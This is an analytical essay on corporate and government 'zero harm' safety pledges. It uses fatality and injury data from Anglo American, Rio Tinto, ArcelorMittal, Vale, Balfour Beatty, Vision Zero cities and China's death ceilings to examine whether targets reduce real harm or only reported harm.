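In 2005, 46 people died at the operations Anglo American managed, according to Mail & Guardian's *Fatalities at Anglo ‘unacceptable’* (2006). Rio Tinto reported two deaths that year, and BHP Billiton, now BHP, reported three in the year to June. Anglo American's count includes contractors, who made up 15 of the 44 deaths it reported for 2006.

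| Year | Deaths at Anglo American |
|---|---|
| 2004, 2005, 2006, 2007 | 49, 46, 44, 40 |
| 2009 | 19 |
| 2015, 2016 | 6, 11 |
| 2018 | 5 |
| 2020, 2021 | 2, 1 |
| 2023, 2024, 2025 | 3, 3, 2 |

Even these figures can change after publication, so a company that announces a year without deaths may have to correct itself months later. Anglo American first reported one death for 2021, but another person died in 2022 from a 2021 accident. ICMM's *Safety Performance Report* assigned that death to 2021.

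Most of the fall came early. Cynthia Carroll, then chief executive, held safety summits in 2007 and joined the South African government and trade unions in a safety initiative in April 2008. Mail & Guardian reports that she also spoke of shutting mine shafts with poor safety performance. In Anglo American (2010), she called zero deaths "the only acceptable number" and said that employees were starting to believe they could reach it. In 2006 the company averaged a fatal accident every ten days. In 2009 it went 54 days without a death, its longest such stretch since listing in London.

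The pledge can't account for all of the fall in deaths at Anglo American, because deaths were falling across South African mining. At the company's South African operations they fell from 32 in 2007 to 17 in 2009, or 47%. Carroll estimated that the country's mines as a whole had improved by around 25% a year over two years, which compounds to 44%, so Anglo American's mines don't seem to have improved much faster than the rest. But Anglo American was the biggest mining company in Africa, so it may have contributed to the national decline.

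Anglo American's later record compares better. Members of ICMM, the mining association, averaged 72 deaths a year in 2012–16 and about 38 in 2022–25, a fall of nearly half. The later average combines the figures in Engineering News' *ICMM reports third consecutive year of increased fatalities among member companies* with the 39 deaths in 2025. Anglo American's average fell by about two-thirds, from 8.5 deaths a year in 2015 and 2016 to 2.7 in 2023–25. It did somewhat better than its peers on this comparison, but that doesn't show that pledging zero helped, because ICMM describes all its members as working towards "a goal of zero harm".

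Rio Tinto and BHP began with few deaths and have made no obvious progress since. Rio Tinto reports five deaths in 2024 and one in 2025, and S&P Global (2024) reports three at BHP's sites over about a year. Both are close to the 2005 figures, although numbers this small vary a lot from year to year and both companies have changed in size. So the big improvement happened at the company with the most deaths to prevent, and it brought that company roughly level with its rivals. It saved many lives, but other companies can learn little from it about how to get from three deaths a year to none.

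The last few deaths on the way to zero may also be harder to foresee. Lightning killed three people at Anglo American's operations in 2006, and in 2018 a platinum worker died after a swarm of bees attacked him.

### Selling the dangerous mines

A mining company's deaths and death rate can both fall because it sells a dangerous mine, even if no miner is any safer. Suppose a company runs two mines, each with 100 million hours of work a year. Five people a year die at the deep mine and one at the shallow mine, so the company's rate is 0.03 deaths per million hours. If it sells the deep mine, its annual deaths fall from six to one and its rate falls to 0.01.

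Anglo American reported that all five people who died at its operations in 2018 worked in thermal coal, platinum or diamonds. The company has since parted with thermal coal and platinum and is separating from De Beers, its diamond business. One of its two reported deaths in 2025 was in the platinum business, which it included in its figures until the businesses split at the end of May. The new owners may run these mines just as safely, but they, rather than Anglo American, will report any deaths there.

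The steelmaker ArcelorMittal also shed some of its worst safety risks by selling operations. *Unions at ArcelorMittal demand that company puts workers first*, by the global union federation IndustriALL, reports 307 deaths at the company's operations over ten years, with the highest numbers in Kazakhstan, Ukraine and South Africa. IndustriALL's *ArcelorMittal* reports that a fire at the company's Kostenko coal mine in Kazakhstan killed 46 workers in October 2023. The company sold its Kazakh business that December.

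The sale may even have made the whole industry look safer. GlobalData's *Safety Trends in Mining 2025* (2025) found that average deaths per company among 54 mining companies fell from 4.3 in 2023 to 3.1 in 2024. That is about 65 fewer deaths in all, and Kostenko alone could account for 46 of them. But the sale does not explain all of that fall, because ArcelorMittal would probably not have had another disaster of that size the following year even if it had kept the mine.

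ArcelorMittal's improvement in 2025 is harder to dismiss, because its figures already excluded the Kazakh mines. Its death rate more than halved to 0.014 per million hours, the lowest in its history, according to SteelRadar. That is the same as the average for ICMM's members. After Kostenko, the company hired outside auditors, who visited over 150 sites, EuropaWire reports. ArcelorMittal (2026) describes more than 3,000 specific safety actions now under way. Six people still died in 2025, according to *ArcelorMittal SA 2025 Annual Report with Sustainability Disclosures*. A boiler explosion in Mexico that year killed a supervisor, and IndustriALL blames it on years of deferred maintenance.

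Other steelmakers were also improving. *Safety and health data report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade association, worldsteel, lists 129 deaths in 2016 and 74 in 2025. Outside China, for which the association has only indirect data, employee deaths fell from 45 to 21, but contractor deaths fell only from 57 to 49. A steelmaker that counted only its own employees could therefore report that it had halved its deaths even if almost as many of its contractors were dying as before.

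### The injury rate beside the zero

Zero deaths is of little use as an annual test of managers at a company where two or three workers die each year. Anglo American has recently averaged 2.7 deaths a year, and at that rate the chance of a year without any is about 7%. If bonuses depended on reaching zero, managers would hardly ever earn them and would soon stop expecting them. Companies therefore pair the goal of zero harm with an injury rate, which they can improve a little each year.

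Anglo American has done this for a long time. For 2007 it set a "stretch target" of cutting its lost-time injury rate by 40%, from 1.58 to 0.94. Its present target is to reduce the rate each year, which is less demanding than it sounds because a bad year makes the next year's target easier. A company whose rate went from 1.5 to 2.0, 1.6, 2.0 and back to 1.5 would have met that target in two years out of four, though it ended where it started. Anglo American's own rate has fallen, though, from 2.66 in 2018 to 1.26 in 2025.

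Rio Tinto's target for 2025 was weaker still. The company's injury rate was 0.37 in both 2023 and 2024, according to its *Becoming Best Operator*, and it then set a target of 0.38, slightly worse than its existing rate. It met the target with a rate of 0.37.

Rio Tinto's injury rate was 0.37 both in a year with five deaths and in a year with one. The rate includes fatal injuries, according to Rio Tinto's *Key performance indicators*, but each counts as one injury, the same as a cut that needs stitches. If Rio Tinto's workforce worked 200 million hours a year, a rate of 0.37 per 200,000 hours would mean 370 injuries, and five deaths would account for only 0.005 of the rate. In the first half of 2026 the rate rose to 0.40 and two people died, according to Rio Tinto's *2026 half year results* (2026). Trott (2026), the chief executive, told shareholders that the deaths "show we are not where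 we need to be", according to *Rio Tinto plc and Rio Tinto Limited 2026 Annual General Meetings*.

Comparing published rates can also mislead, because companies use different units. Rio Tinto's rate of 0.37 counts injuries per 200,000 hours, while Anglo American's 1.26 counts them per million. Per million hours, Rio Tinto's rate is 1.85, about 47% higher than Anglo American's.

In 2018 the annual bonuses of Anglo American's executive directors and senior managers included targets for the recordable injury rate and for how well they managed fatal risks. That year the company also introduced a "safety deductor" to tie bonuses more closely to eliminating deaths. A bonus paid only for zero deaths may never be earned, but a deduction avoids this problem because managers start with the money and lose some of it. The deduction has to be large, because a manager who can gain more from a lower injury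 rate than she loses after a death has a stronger financial reason to prevent minor injuries than fatal ones.

The target for managing fatal risks is closer to a safeguard commitment. In 2018 Anglo American began tracking each month how many planned checks on critical controls its mines had completed and how often the controls had fallen short. A bonus for completing checks depends less on luck than a bonus for a low injury rate.

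### What the companies call zero now

Companies have mostly kept the word "zero" but changed the measures that support it. Shell's "Goal Zero ambition" is to have no leaks and cause no harm to people, with no target date. Shell's *Our approach to safety* describes a review the company did before it began changing its methods in 2020. Shell concluded that Goal Zero and its life-saving rules had strengthened safety since the early 2000s, but that it had "not been able to sustainably eliminate all fatal incidents". It kept the goal and put more effort into how people, equipment and work systems interact. In 2021 it introduced a rate for serious injuries and deaths, according to Shell's *Safety*.

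Anglo American (2026) has also begun to concentrate on injuries that keep someone off work for more than 13 days. Worldsteel found that 92% of steel sites now try to identify incidents that could have killed or seriously injured someone, whatever harm they did, and that about a fifth of incidents fall into this group. These measures partly address the complaint that zero harm makes firms spend as much effort on cut fingers as on falling rock. They don't redefine zero harm, because the companies still promise the same thing.

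| Company | Current wording | Recent deaths | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo American | "our goal of zero harm" | 3 in 2024, 2 in 2025 | Missed each year, by its own annual target |
| Rio Tinto | "Reach zero fatalities and eliminate workplace injuries and catastrophic events" | 5 in 2024, 1 in 2025 | Missed so far; listed as a target with no year |
| BHP | "Eliminating fatalities remains our highest priority" | 1 in July 2026 | Open |
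| Shell | "no harm and no leaks" | 4 in 2025 | Open, though Shell admits it has not got there |
| ArcelorMittal | "zero fatality and serious injury company" | 6 in 2025 | Open |

"Open" means that the wording sets no test the company could fail. BHP (2026) stated its priority directly above the news that a worker had died at its Peak Downs coal mine. The death did not contradict the statement, because a priority sets no limit on deaths. ArcelorMittal's internal campaign, "Believe in Zero", is now in a phase called "Making Zero Happen", which sounds more like a promise of results but still has no date.

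The number of recent deaths a company reports also depends on whom it counts. The four deaths at Shell recorded in MarketBeat's *Shell Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* were in businesses that Shell operates. Shell's *Safety data* explains that the company leaves out some contractors who work under their own safety systems. It also left out three deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, though it disclosed them in a note. Shell says its treatment of contractors follows industry practice, which makes its figures easier to compare with other oil companies' but still leaves them incomplete.

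A company might prefer a rate target to a zero-harm pledge because its fatality rate can fall even when deaths rise, as happened across the oil and gas industry in 2024. Producers had 32 deaths that year, or 0.77 per 100 million hours worked, according to JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* (2025). The rate had been 0.82 in 2023, but deaths rose from about 27 because people worked 26% more hours.

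A zero-harm goal without a date is easy to retain because there is no penalty for missing it. Giving it up is awkward. When Laing O'Rourke did so, a union and other safety professionals objected. A member of ICMM would also be abandoning a goal that the whole association shares. ICMM's chief executive, Rohitesh Dhawan, admitted in Mining Technology that "we have still not achieved our goal of zero harm", and the only result was further effort. That may be the right response to a moral aim, but the yearly figures are more useful than the aim for judging a company.

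### "Mariana, never again"

A promise that something will never happen again has no deadline either, but a single event can break it.

In November 2015 a dam holding mining waste failed near Mariana in south-eastern Brazil, at a site that Vale and BHP Billiton jointly owned, killing nineteen people. UNDRR, the UN's office for disaster risk, reports that the sludge destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues and travelled 620 km to the Atlantic. Vale later appointed a new chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, who announced the slogan "Mariana, never again" to shareholders, employees and the Brazilian public, according to The Conversation's *Brumadinho dam collapse*.

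On 25 January 2019, Dam I at Vale's Córrego do Feijão mine in Brumadinho failed and killed 270 people. ICMM counts only workers, so its total of 287 deaths for the year includes 250 of the 270. The other 20 or so don't appear in the industry's safety record, and a pledge of zero harm to the workforce would not have covered them.

In April, Vale (2019) wrote that it had taken measures after Mariana to prevent a similar event in its direct operations, but none of them appeared in the slogan. A resident of Brumadinho who heard the slogan in 2018 couldn't tell from it which dams Vale considered dangerous, what the company was doing about them or when it would finish. Until the dam broke, someone who knew only the slogan couldn't tell whether Vale was keeping its promise.

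Vale's next promise was far more specific. Within days of the collapse, Schvartsman said the company would take 19 similar dams out of use over three years, at a cost of 5 billion reais (about $1.3 billion). Spring and Teixeira report in *Vale to end use and dismantle all upstream dams after disaster* that he expected this to cut iron ore output by as much as 10%. This is a safeguard commitment that outsiders can check by counting dams. Keeping the earlier promise of "never again" meant stopping production at working mines, which the slogan left out and Vale announced only after the second disaster.

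Schvartsman stepped down in March 2019 after state and federal prosecutors recommended his removal, according to *Vale’s CEO, other execs, to step down after Brazil dam burst*. In January 2020 state prosecutors charged him, alleging that he had known of safety problems at the dam and helped to hide them. One of the prosecutors, Willian Coelho, called "Mariana Never Again" a "false slogan" and accused Schvartsman of creating incentives to protect Vale's market value instead of avoiding risks. Vale said it was perplexed by the accusations of fraud, and a judge had yet to rule on the charges when BusinessLIVE's *From saviour to villain for former Vale chief Fabio Schvartsman* (2020) appeared. The "Mariana Never Again" promise was *missed* whether or not Schvartsman knew of the problems.

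### Balfour Beatty's Zero Harm

The British builder Balfour Beatty began its Zero Harm programme in 2008 with the aim of eliminating deaths and permanently disabling injuries among employees and contractors, any injuries to members of the public, and long-term harm to anyone's health (Balfour Beatty, 2012). The goal did not cover less serious injuries to workers, such as a sprained ankle.

Five people died in 2010 and five more in 2011, when all the deaths were at Gammon, a joint venture in Hong Kong. The company called the figure "unacceptably high" and admitted that progress had stalled. It still credited Zero Harm with a real impact, and noted that its accident rate was about two-thirds lower than ten years earlier. But the programme was only three years old, so at least part of that fall, and perhaps most of it, happened before the programme began.

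Balfour Beatty still uses the name Zero Harm. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* refers to "our enduring commitment to Zero Harm", and in the United States Balfour Beatty (2025) described Zero Harm as a "safety culture" when it recognised live traffic as a fatal risk to its crews. The commitments under the name are now quite different. The company's *Zero Harm* page lists four "Golden Rules": be fit for work, get a briefing before starting, report anything unsafe, and stop if conditions change.

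These rules are sensible, and a site manager can check most of them, but they are promises about how workers will behave, whereas the 2008 list was about what would happen to them. If a trench collapses on a labourer who was fit, briefed and alert, nobody has broken a Golden Rule, although the company has failed to meet its 2008 aim. The rules also put much of the burden on workers. Sweden's road designers, by contrast, took responsibility for what happens when people make mistakes. The closest label for Balfour Beatty's pledge is *redefined*, although the company has not disowned its original aim.

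There is little sign that the zero programmes of big contractors transformed British construction. Deaths averaged 43 a year in the five years to 2014/15, when Balfour Beatty, BAM Nuttall and Laing O'Rourke all had such programmes, and there were 55 in 2023/24. Build UK's *Accident Survey Report 2023/2024* (2025) covers 21 large contractors, which had 1.53 deaths per 100,000 workers against 2.60 for the whole industry. The difference could be due to chance, because the contractors' rate is based on only three deaths. At the industry's rate, they would have expected about five deaths a year, and three or fewer about one year in four.

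## Whether targets reduce harm or only reported harm

In *UK construction safety* (2017), Fred Sherratt and Andrew Dainty compared large British contractors that promised zero harm with those that didn't. They took 20 of the country's biggest contractors by turnover, checked the companies' websites for a zero policy, and added up accident data from 2011/12 to 2014/15. *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critique by the accident investigation firm Neucom, gives their totals.

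| | Nine contractors with a zero policy | Eleven without |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Major injuries, such as amputations and most broken bones | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and major injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that workers were marginally more likely to have a serious accident on a site run by a zero company. They also found no evidence that the zero companies had improved more than the others, according to a passage quoted in SafetyRisk's *The Zero Safety Paradox*. The second finding matters more, because a policy that halved serious injuries would probably have shown up even in a comparison this rough.

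The first finding could easily be chance. The rates imply that the zero group did about £31 billion of work, 58% of the total, and the other group about £22 billion. If both groups were equally dangerous, all four deaths would fall in the zero group about one time in nine, and a gap as wide as 7 against 6 would arise about one time in six. Because the published rates are rounded, the true gap could be from almost nothing to about a third.

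Turnover is also a poor measure of exposure. A contractor fitting out a hospital with expensive equipment may need far fewer hours of labour per million pounds than one digging foundations, and its workers face different dangers. The companies with the most dangerous work may also have had the most reason to adopt a zero policy, so they could have more injuries even if the policy helped.

### Zero on the website and zero on the site

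Neucom, which supports zero harm, thinks Sherratt and Dainty put at least one company in the wrong group. It says three of the four deaths happened at Laing O'Rourke, which had its Mission Zero programme at the time. Neucom argues that the programme existed in the boardroom but not on many of the sites. One of the three men worked in a concrete panel factory, where an 11-ton panel fell on him. Staff had raised concerns beforehand, and the judge blamed the two Laing O'Rourke companies involved for failing to provide a safe place or system of work. They pleaded guilty, and the court fined them £1.3 million and £1.2 million.

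Neucom also cites the safety director of another major contractor. Though it was not apparent from the company's website, he told a trade magazine that the company's zero harm was "a form of window dressing for clients" while it concentrated on what it saw as the major risks.

If Laing O'Rourke moves to the other group, the zero group has one death and the other group has three, so the comparison favours zero. But Neucom moved the company knowing that people had died there, and used the failings behind the deaths as evidence that it hadn't really adopted zero. Anyone who sorts companies this way will find that zero works, because a company that fails badly enough stops counting as a zero company. A fair test would have auditors visit all 20 contractors and classify them without knowing their accident records.

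The websites Sherratt and Dainty used are better evidence for some questions than for others. They can't show whether zero harm works when managers apply it properly, because that depends on what happened on the building sites. But a client choosing between two builders, or a regulator assessing a public pledge, sees only the pledge. If many companies make the pledge and few carry it out, it is of little use to the client or regulator, even if those few do very well.

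The defenders' other evidence comes from studies inside committed companies. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite research, some of it their own, which found that zero companies gave workers more say than other leading firms did, and that their managers asked questions more often than they gave orders. They also report that adopting zero often led to significant safety improvements, though they call the research so far limited. One of their success stories is an aluminium smelter in New Zealand. Sherratt and Dainty point out that the smelter treated zero as a goal, which the defenders say companies shouldn't do, and reached it by persisting with the *hierarchy of control*, the long-established practice of removing a hazard where possible before relying on people to avoid it. They want evidence that safety improves "because of and not in spite of zero".

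A study of a single successful company cannot show whether a zero-harm pledge itself reduced harm. A smelter that adopts a zero-harm target usually changes its managers' priorities, its equipment and its training at about the same time. To isolate the pledge's effect, researchers would need to compare such companies with others that made the same practical changes without promising zero harm.

### Cities with and without the pledge

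Vision Zero cities offer a larger sample, and road deaths are harder to hide than broken bones. When *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (2023) was published, at least 68 American cities had pledged to eliminate traffic deaths. The paper covers 18 of the earliest, using records from 2007 to 2019. Only two of the 18 had a statistically significant fall in total deaths after the pledge.

This is weaker evidence against the pledges than it seems, because most cities have too few deaths for a moderate improvement to stand out from chance variation. Suppose a city averages 30 deaths a year for the seven years before its pledge and 24 a year for the five years after it. Despite this 20% fall, the city would have only about an even chance of passing the usual statistical test. But if all 18 cities had been like this one, about nine would have passed. So the typical effect on total deaths was probably smaller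 than 20%, unless something else was pushing deaths up at the same time.

CBS News examined traffic deaths from 2016 to 2021 and found that they had risen in 22 of the 27 cities with Vision Zero programmes in place by 2019. Deaths also rose nationally late in that period, so the figure can't show that the pledges failed. The result also depends on the years chosen. CBS News lists San Francisco among the few cities where deaths fell, but the city's average hardly changed over the full eleven years of its pledge.

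Supporters reply that most of these cities never really tried. In Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities Are Investing, Vision Zero Is Working* (2025), they complain that too many places pass a commitment and draw up a plan "without following through with action". Los Angeles's record supports this. But the reply has the same weakness as Neucom's. If only the cities that rebuild their streets count as Vision Zero cities, the evidence supports rebuilding streets, which a city can do without a pledge. To defend the pledge itself, supporters would have to show that cities build more barriers and crossings after pledging than similar cities that don't pledge. This would be easier to test than an effect on deaths, since a city builds far more crossings in a year than it has fatal crashes.

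CBS News describes the drop in crashes around completed projects as well documented. Some of that drop is an illusion caused by selection bias, which *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses* (2017) examines using New York's method of choosing which roads to treat first. Suppose a thousand junctions are equally dangerous, each averaging two serious crashes in five years. By luck alone, about 53 of them will have five or more, with an average of 5.4. A city that treats the junctions with the worst records will pick these. Over the next five years they will average two crashes again, a fall of 63%, even if the work had no effect. Real junctions do differ in danger, so the illusion is usually smaller than this, but a before-and-after comparison will nearly always overstate the benefit of the work.

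Sweden is the most important case, but it is hard to test with a simple before-and-after comparison because Swedish road deaths were already falling before Parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997. Researchers can compare Sweden with a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of other countries that tracks Sweden closely in the years before 1997. If Sweden does better than the synthetic control after that, the difference is an estimate of the policy's effect. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026) applies this method with nine comparison countries, using deaths from 1970 to 2015 divided by the distance people travelled.

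Sweden's roads were already unusually safe, which makes them hard to match with a weighted average of other countries. If three other countries have 8, 10 and 12 deaths per billion kilometres, no weighted average of them can equal Sweden's 6. The analysis therefore uses an adjusted version of the method, which corrects the remaining mismatch with a statistical model and limits the size of the correction, so any estimate depends partly on that model. To test the method, the analysts used it to predict Swedish deaths over three-year periods starting between 1981 and 1994, before Vision Zero could affect them. This is a sensible check, but it doesn't address the fact that other countries copied many of Sweden's measures. If some of the comparison countries did so, the estimate would understate what the measures achieved.

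### China's death ceilings

In all of these comparisons, the researchers had to trust the reported counts. Two economists studied a safety programme in China in which officials' careers depended on such counts, and concluded that many of the figures were probably false.

In February 2004 China's national work-safety regulator announced "death ceilings" for every province. These capped the number of deaths in coal mining, farming, railways, fires, road crashes and several other categories, as well as the total for all accidental deaths. The national aim for the first year was a cut of 2.5%. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the *People's Daily* printed the figures beside the ceilings. A provincial official whose province exceeded its ceiling could expect to miss promotion. The economist Raymond Fisman gives an example in *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview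 with the American Economic Association: a leader might be allowed 1,300 deaths without any consequences, but one more would probably stop him from rising further.

The programme seemed to work very well. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012.

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, collected the published figures by hand and divided each province's deaths by its ceiling. A ratio of 1.02, for example, means that the province went 2% over. Accidents depend partly on luck, so if nobody had manipulated the numbers, about as many provinces should have finished just above 1 as just below it. Instead, the ratios clustered at or just under 1 and fell off sharply above it. Chance would very rarely produce a gap as large as the one estimated for all accidental deaths combined. If that estimate is on the logarithmic scale usual for this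 test, provinces were about fifteen times as likely to finish just under the ceiling as just over it.

All the other categories had a similar break at the ceiling. The break was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are hard to conceal or reclassify.

The timing is equally suspicious. Fisman and Wang found no such break in the running totals after three quarters of the year, except in coal mining, where many provinces were already close to their limit for the whole year. The break appeared in the last three months, when officials knew how many more deaths they could report without exceeding the limit.

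One way to keep a death out of the count was to delay it. A death from a crash counted as a road death only if it happened within seven days, and officials could record a later death as natural. According to a Chinese newspaper report that Fisman and Wang cite, this gave officials a reason to keep badly injured people alive for at least a week, especially towards the end of the year. Another way was to argue about what counted as work. In 2007 the regulator had to issue a note saying that deaths at unlicensed firms were workplace deaths too, but the note had no legal force.

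Besides following an implausible pattern, the figures were implausibly low. China's official workplace death rate in 2005 was 1.8 per 100,000 people, almost the same as in the United States. Fisman told the interviewer that a Chinese worker's real chance of dying on the job had been more than ten times an American's.

The ceilings may still have saved some lives. Officials near their limit in October could have closed a dangerous mine until January. This would also have produced a cluster of results just below the ceiling, and it would have kept some miners alive, at least until the mine reopened. Fisman and Wang think manipulation explains the pattern better. The smaller break for fires and large accidents supports them, though such accidents may also be harder to prevent at short notice. The two researchers accept that they can't rule out real improvements alongside the false ones, because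 they had no reliable data on output or safety spending. Fisman claims only that officials found some way to "fudge the numbers", not that deaths went unreported.

### Passing the target down

Many provinces then gave city officials similar incentives through "no safety, no promotion" rules, which allowed an official to be promoted only if his city stayed within its share of the provincial ceiling. Guangdong was first, in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provincial authorities had such rules by June 2015.

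Fisman and Wang describe the result as larger declines in deaths, but they mainly measured how often provinces exceeded their death ceilings. Provinces that adopted the rules during the study did so in 19% of cases before adoption and 12% after. After adjusting for year, province, type of accident and economic growth, Fisman and Wang estimated a drop of about ten percentage points. That is a large effect, but the evidence for it is weak, significant only at the 10% level. When they used the ratio of deaths to the ceiling instead, they found no significant change. Among provinces that stayed under their ceilings, results looked almost the same with or without the rules.

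The local rules seem to have helped provinces finish slightly under their targets when they would otherwise have gone slightly over. City officials may have done this by inspecting more building sites. But they also report the figures to the province, and Fisman and Wang suggest that giving both levels the same incentive may have made it easier for them to collude. Deming's complaint about giving targets to people who can't change the system applies here too, except that these officials could change the figures.

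The programme is an extreme case because officials' careers were at stake and the same officials did the counting. But deaths are about the hardest kind of harm to misreport, which is why Fisman thinks people should worry more about measures that are easier to manipulate. A foreman can hide a sprained wrist, for example, by giving the worker a week of desk work.

### What a bonus does to an injury count

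Suppose each member of a crew of twenty will get $500 if nobody has a recordable injury this quarter. One of them cuts her hand and needs stitches. If she reports it, the crew loses $10,000, most of it her coworkers' money. Nobody has told her to lie, but she can save the bonus by going to her own doctor and saying she cut herself in her kitchen, and her foreman may never know.

The company's own managers have similar reasons not to look too closely. SafetyRisk, drawing on the safety writer Sidney Dekker, lists some rewards for a low injury count: cheaper insurance and compensation, a better chance of winning or keeping contracts, and fewer visits from inspectors. A company gets these rewards whether its target is zero or a rate, or if it has no target.

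How strongly a bonus encourages people to hide an injury depends on whether reporting it would lose the crew the bonus. At a site that averages two recordable injuries a quarter, a crew with a bonus for zero injuries could collect it only by hiding at least one injury in 86% of quarters. With a bonus for three or fewer, the crew would have to hide injuries in only 14% of quarters. A looser target therefore gives people a reason to hide injuries much less often, but once three injuries have been recorded, the fourth person hurt is under just as much pressure as the first person hurt under a zero target.

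A company could instead take $50 from each worker's bonus for every injury. Reporting the cut would then cost the crew $1,000, so the temptation to hide it is a tenth as strong, though it now applies to every injury. There is also no threshold to stay under, so the temptation doesn't grow near the end of the quarter. A crew that has already reported an injury still has money to lose, whereas under the bonus for zero it has no more money to gain that quarter from being careful or hiding injuries.

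None of these designs removes the problem, because each pays people for a number they report themselves. The company could instead pay crews for something they lose no money by reporting honestly, such as a missing guard rail, or it could pay no bonus. Martin's Zero Defects programme paid no bonuses, so a worker who reported a fault did not cost her colleagues any money.

### What comes from zero itself

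Some Chinese provinces could have more than 10,000 deaths a year and still meet their ceilings. So false reporting can arise under any target, not just a zero pledge, if there is a reward for meeting it and somebody is able to change the count. Zwetsloot and colleagues are right to list economic incentives for reaching zero among the misuses of the idea, but the same incentives would be a misuse of almost any target.

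A zero target makes the problem worse when companies reward meeting it, because it is the strictest target possible. At the site with two injuries a quarter, managers who insist on zero will usually get either a missed target or a false report. A rate target can be just as harmful if it is set far below what the site can achieve, but whoever sets a rate must at least consider what is achievable. Zero is appealing partly because companies can adopt it without considering this.

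Another distortion comes more directly from the word "zero". If every injury is preventable and the goal is none, managers have to respond to every injury, however slight. The article on SafetyRisk describes an employee who tripped over his own feet in a dry car park and sprained his ankle. The site safety manager's boss then asked for a "safe walking" procedure and training, at a plant where hundreds of others were doing highly hazardous work. The safety manager objected that these people had been walking since they were two. A rate target would also have counted the sprain, but a manager who was allowed a few injuries a year could have chosen not to act on it.

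It is less clear whether a zero target encourages people to hide injuries when no money is involved. The first person hurt after 400 days without an injury ends everyone's record, and may be ashamed to report it even if she loses no money. But Zwetsloot and colleagues found more of a "just culture", where people can report mistakes without fear of unfair blame, in companies committed to zero than in other leading firms. Zero targets could encourage hiding in some companies and not in others. The committed firms had agreed to be studied, and a firm that punishes people for reporting injuries is unlikely to agree to that.

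Zero also has an advantage over a ceiling that moves, because success can't make the target any stricter. In China, each year's ceiling closely followed the previous year's deaths. Fisman and Wang's estimates imply that a province which reported 10% fewer deaths got a ceiling about 6% lower the next year. Economists call this a *ratchet effect*, and it gives officials a reason not to do too well. Fisman and Wang checked whether provinces had padded their figures to keep future ceilings high, and found no sign of it in the one category with data from before 2004. But officials could also have responded to the incentive by putting off real improvements until they needed them.

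False zeros are harder to spot than figures that bunch under a ceiling. Fisman and Wang could see too many results just below the ceiling and too few just above it, but a target of zero doesn't allow that comparison because no result can fall below it. An auditor can still work out how many clean records to expect. Among a hundred sites that average two injuries a quarter, about 14 should have none in a given quarter. If 40 report none, some sites are probably much safer than others, or some are hiding injuries. To find out which, the auditor would have to visit a few of the clean sites, ask the first-aider how many bandages she has used, and compare the answer with the injury log.

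## What a low count says about rare disasters

An accurate record of no deaths can still be poor evidence of safety. Suppose a firm has 10,000 workers, each with a 3.5 in 100,000 chance of dying at work in a year. The firm should expect 0.35 deaths a year, or about one every three years, and has a 70% chance (e^(−0.35)) of a year without any. A rival of the same size with half the risk has an 84% chance of a year without a death.

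A client who compares the two firms' deaths over a single year will find a tie 63% of the time. Otherwise, the more dangerous firm will have the better record in nearly a third of cases. If the client picks one of the firms at random and learns only that it had a year without deaths, the chance that it is the safer one rises from 50% to 54%. It would take about 17 such years in a row to raise that chance to 95%.

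### The rule of three

The same arithmetic shows how large the risk could be despite a clean record. Suppose an engineer runs n independent trials, each with the same small chance p of failure. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). When np is 3, this is about 5%. So if the true risk were above 3/n, a clean record would be less than 5% likely. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as the upper limit of the risk, with 95% confidence, and call this the *rule of three*.

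For the firm with 10,000 workers, one clean year gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, or 30 per 100,000. That is more than eight times the risk its workers actually face in the example.

To show that a risk is below one in a million, a company needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million. To have a good chance of passing, the product must be much safer than the limit. A product that fails once in two million trials, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million without a failure.

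The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. An engineer who opens and closes a valve three million times in a warm laboratory has learned little about how it behaves in frost.

### Counting injuries instead

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) tests whether counting recordable injuries, which are much more common than deaths, solves the problem. (TRIR is the total recordable incident rate, another name for the recordable injury rate.) Ten construction companies provided monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. The paper puts the total at 3.26 trillion hours, as does the 2021 journal version by Hallowell and colleagues. That would mean about 11 million full-time workers at each company, so the true total was presumably 3.26 billion.

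They first worked out how much an injury rate can vary by luck. One of their invented companies has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours. Another has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The first looks nearly twice as dangerous, but its true rate could plausibly be from 0.69 to 2.95, and the second's from 0.54 to 1.19. If the two were equally dangerous, luck would make the first look at least this much worse about one time in seven. By the same method, a company needs about 300 million hours of work to justify reporting a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place.

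Even a very large company can read too much into small changes in its rate. Rio Tinto set a target of 0.38 and achieved 0.37. If its workforce worked 200 million hours that year, chance alone could have moved the rate by about 0.04 in either direction.

Hallowell and colleagues then fitted statistical models to each company's past rates and checked how well the models predicted later rates. The best model was right in only 2–4% of trials, so they concluded that the rate is "96-98% random". That percentage comes from how often the predictions failed, and a company's rate can be unpredictable from month to month even if its ten-year average is informative. The researchers found that a company needs at least 100 months of data for its past rate to be a reasonable guide to its future one, and by then its managers, methods and type of work may have changed.

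They also found no association between injury rates and deaths, and inferred that the two happen for different reasons. The first finding fits ICMM's figures for mining companies. It also fits American construction, where ENR reports that injury rates had declined over a decade without a corresponding fall in death rates. The inference about causes is less secure. The paper doesn't give the number of deaths, but if the companies worked 3.26 billion hours at the death rate in the example above, the 1,800 monthly records would include only about 57 deaths. With so few deaths, the study could easily have missed a modest link. Still, this evidence doesn't support using injury rates to choose the contractor least likely to kill someone.

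### Texas City

In July 2004, managers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, told the head of the company's refining business that the refinery had its "best ever" recordable injury rate. Eight months later, on 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

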